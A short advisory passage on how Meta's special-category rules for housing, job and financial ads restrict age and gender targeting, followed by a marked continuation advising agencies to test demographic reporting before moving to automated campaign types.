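On Meta, the subject of an ad limits the agency more than how automated the campaign is. For housing, jobs and financial products, Meta requires the audience to include all genders and, in the United States, everyone aged 18 and over. An agency running such an ad cannot set delivery by gender or age however it builds the campaign, so it depends on whatever correction Meta applies.

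Before moving an existing campaign to an automated type, an agency should run a small trial in its own account to check whether the reports break down impressions and conversions by the groups in its target, and whether it can still run a separate campaign for each group. If the reports lack that breakdown, the agency would do better to stay with an ordinary search campaign, where it can at least measure the gap.
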